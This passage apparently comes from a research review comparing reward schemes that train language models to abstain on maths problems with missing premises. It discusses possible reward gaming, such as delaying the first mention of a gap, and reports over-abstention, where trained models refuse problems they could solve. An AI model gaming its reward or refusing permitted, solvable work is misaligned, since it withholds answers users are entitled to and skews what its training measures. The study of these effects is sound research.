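| Premise missing, abstains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Premise missing, answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
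| Solvable, correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Solvable, wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Solvable, abstains | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Truncated during reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A truncated trace fails the format check because it never closes its reasoning or gives a final answer, so even a mistaken abstention scores one point more than running out of tokens. Under plain reinforcement learning, a truncated trace on a solvable problem probably scored higher than a mistaken abstention, which scored −1. The judge checks for an abstention or a correct answer, and a truncated trace contains neither, so it would score 0. Running out of tokens would then have a better expected score than abstaining, unless the problem was more likely than not to be faulty.

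Judge-Then-Solve raised abstention on incomplete questions to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model and 72.4% for Qwen. Both models then abstained more than 99% of the time when they recognised a gap. Their responses to these questions averaged about 350 tokens, down from more than 2,600. Qwen improved less because it noticed only 72.9% of the gaps.

Ranking truncation differently against abstention may have contributed to the gain over plain reinforcement learning, but the two methods also differ in fine-tuning, response format and token limit. The DeepSeek model had 16,384 tokens under plain reinforcement learning and 8,192 under Judge-Then-Solve. Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once. Without the length term, Judge-Then-Solve still reached 79.7% and 67.7%, so most of the DeepSeek model's gain came from other parts of the method.

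Plain reinforcement learning also changed how the models reasoned about hard problems that do have answers. On 450 olympiad-level problems, Qwen's average response shrank from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, and a language model grading the reasoning counted 40% fewer instances of unproductive hesitation. The share of problems solved in eight attempts barely changed, so some of the long reasoning seems to have been unnecessary, at least in this model.

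Unlike these rewards, the reward in *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives extra credit for saying what is missing. An explicit abstention on an unanswerable problem scores 0.3, and correctly identifying the missing information adds 0.7. On the problem about James's sprints, "I don't know" would score 0.3 and "the length of a sprint is missing" would score 1. A response that doesn't abstain scores nothing, so a truncated trace would also score nothing.

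### Penalising reasoning after the gap appears

Models often mention a missing premise early and then keep going. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalise this directly with a reward called SURE (Sufficiency-aware Reasoning Efficiency):

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\cdot\text{acc} - 0.5\cdot\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A language model looks for that sentence in the first 1,000 tokens. If it finds none, the penalty is zero.

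Suppose a model writes in sentence 10 that the sprint length is missing. It scores 0.95 if it abstains after sentence 11, 0.63 if it abstains after 40 sentences, and 0.13 if it invents a sprint length and answers after 40 sentences.

One drawback is that a model that answers without ever mentioning the gap scores 0.5, more than one that mentions the gap and then answers. A model could also raise its score by delaying the first mention. The researchers checked for this and found that models mostly shortened their reasoning instead, while the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

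They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on data in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. They compared SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and with accuracy minus a length penalty of 0.0001 per token. That penalty began after 200 tokens for the smaller models and after 512 for the largest. The average results were:

| Reward | Reasoning, unanswerable (tokens) | Reasoning, answerable (tokens) | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
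|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy with length penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |

SURE made reasoning 44% shorter overall and preserved accuracy much better than the length penalty did. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average according to the paper's summary, but the results section gives a rise of 0.175 in the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained. The 14.7% can't be the same gain expressed as a relative increase, because the starting share would have to be 1.19, and a share can't exceed 1. The two figures are probably gains of 14.7 and 17.5 percentage points, averaged over different sets of results.

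The models seem to have abstained more mostly because they were rewarded for correct abstentions on data that included unanswerable questions, not because extra reasoning was penalized. All three rewards give credit for justified abstentions, and all three raised abstention. On the arithmetic test, the four models abstained on an average of 69% of unanswerable questions when trained with SURE, compared with 71% with the accuracy-only reward and 73% with the length penalty. SURE's own contribution was shorter reasoning with little loss of accuracy.

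On a missing-premise problem, a trace that identifies the gap early but is still running at the 4,096-token limit would score close to zero if it counted as inaccurate, while a prompt abstention would score nearly 1. Masking the trace would give it an advantage of zero, which is still lower than the advantage of a justified abstention with an above-average reward.

### Stopping partway through

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat abstention as an action the model can take at any token. Stopping earns a fixed reward r⊥, finishing with a correct answer earns 1, and finishing with a wrong one earns 0. A trace that runs out of tokens never reaches either kind of ending and also earns 0. The rule is to stop as soon as

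$$V(x, y_{1:t}) < r_\perp$$

where V is the probability of eventually giving a correct answer, based on the problem x and the tokens written so far. If r⊥ is 0.3, the circle trace should continue at 5,000 tokens, where its chance is 63%, and stop near the limit, where it has fallen to 14%. On a missing-premise problem with no correct answer, V is zero from the start, so any positive r⊥ makes it best to stop immediately.

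The researchers prove that the rule never does worse than a model that doesn't abstain, if V is exact. The rule can do worse than one that decides only at a fixed token, because a trace that looks hopeless early may recover.

They trained a small network to estimate V from the language model's internal activations and stopped generation when the estimate fell too low. They didn't train the language model itself to use the stop action. Phi-3-mini normally got 16% of olympiad problems right. When the rule stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative. But those correct answers covered only 6.4% of all the problems, so more than half of the model's usual correct answers were lost. The trade-off is less severe when the rule stops fewer attempts.

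All the mathematics problems in these tests had answers. The results show that a model's activations contain information about whether an attempt will succeed, but they do not show whether the method can detect a missing premise. An estimator trained only on solvable problems might assign a high chance of success to a faulty problem that looked familiar.

### Refusing problems that have answers

The main cost of rewarding abstention is over-abstention, where the model declines to answer problems it could have solved. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, produced an extreme case. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong or unreadable answer. The model initially got about 70% of its answers right, so attempting an average problem breaks even when

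$$0.701 - 0.299\,\lambda = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda \approx 2.34$$

With a penalty a quarter of that size, the trained models abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. With a penalty four times as large, they abstained on at least 99%, including problems the model had always solved before training.

With the large penalty, about 9.4, abstaining is worthwhile only when the chance of success is below 90%, so the models should have kept answering the problems they always got right. They seem to have learned to abstain in general, without judging each problem. A model can avoid this if it starts close to the break-even point, because training can then improve its accuracy enough to make answering worthwhile before it learns to abstain in general.

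The share of unanswerable problems in the training data has a similar effect. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability u that a problem is faulty, and that it would solve it with probability q if it isn't. Under the reward in *The Hallucination Tax*, refusing has an expected score of u and answering has one of (1 − u)q, so refusing is better when

$$q < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If the model couldn't tell faulty problems from sound ones at all, u would equal the faulty problems' share of the data. With 10% SUM problems, it should refuse any problem it had less than an 11% chance of solving. With 30%, the cutoff would be 43%, and with 50%, it should refuse every problem it wasn't certain to solve. Real models can partly tell the difference, so they lose less accuracy than this would suggest. With 50% SUM problems, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B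 and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered and found that about 13% did not qualify as unanswerable. Any that still had an answer would have taught the models to refuse solvable problems.

Gu and colleagues' reward gives −1 for mistaken abstention, which is a partial remedy. Even if a model has no chance of solving a problem, abstaining raises its expected reward only when the problem is more likely than not to be faulty. The effect was visible in Judge-Then-Solve, where Qwen answered only 76.8% of complete questions after the initial fine-tuning and 95.9% after reinforcement learning without the length term. With the length term, the final rates were 94.7% for Qwen and 92.4% for the DeepSeek model. Both models had answered 100% before any training.

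The loss of correct answers was larger than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the correct rate fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. However, its grader excludes abstentions before judging correctness, so these rates seem to cover only the questions the models answered. Multiplying the lower rates by the answer rates gives about 80% and 88% of all complete questions, a loss of roughly 12 and 9 percentage points.

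SURE also leads models to decline answerable questions. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B trained with SURE declined 18.4% of them, compared with 33.3% for a method that used the model's activations to decide when to stop reasoning.

### The missing test

In all these studies, abstaining scores higher than running out of tokens when a premise is missing. On solvable problems, the order varies. The table gives rewards and, where a paper has no separate rule for truncated traces, the score that its formula or grader would most likely give them:

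| Study | Abstaining, no answer exists | Abstaining, answer exists | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues, three-valued | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Pan and colleagues, before the adjustment | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gu and colleagues, plain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gu and colleagues, Judge-Then-Solve | 3 | 1 | About 0 |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Up to 1 | Up to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
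| Bottman and Oblomkov | Not tested | 0 | −λ |
| Davidov and colleagues | r⊥ | r⊥ | 0 |

TIAR's adjustment never ranks an abstention below a truncated trace. The abstention starts at least one point ahead, and with λ at 1 the adjustment lowers the abstention's advantage by less than one point whenever the group contains a failure.

When no answer exists, these rewards usually make abstaining score higher than both guessing and running out of tokens, so a rise in abstention can't show which of the two differences caused it. Short token limits in some of the experiments make truncation an even less likely cause. Pan and colleagues, for example, allowed 2,048 tokens for factual questions that rarely need long reasoning.

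No published study appears to have varied only the scoring of truncated traces and measured the effect on abstention. The masking experiments by He and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues varied that scoring but measured accuracy, reward and truncation. The experiments in this section did measure abstention, but they changed the reward for abstaining or the training problems.

For a direct test, researchers would take a model that sometimes abstains and train several copies of it on the same problems. They would score truncated traces as wrong for some copies and mask them for others. They would then give each copy Fan's paired questions, with enough tokens to finish, and count abstentions, invented answers and unfinished responses separately.

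If scoring truncation as wrong makes models less willing to abstain, the masked copies should abstain more. The derivations suggest that they wouldn't, because masking removes the penalty for truncation but not the one for abstaining. A first step that needs no new training would be to give the same questions to the models that He and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues have already trained.
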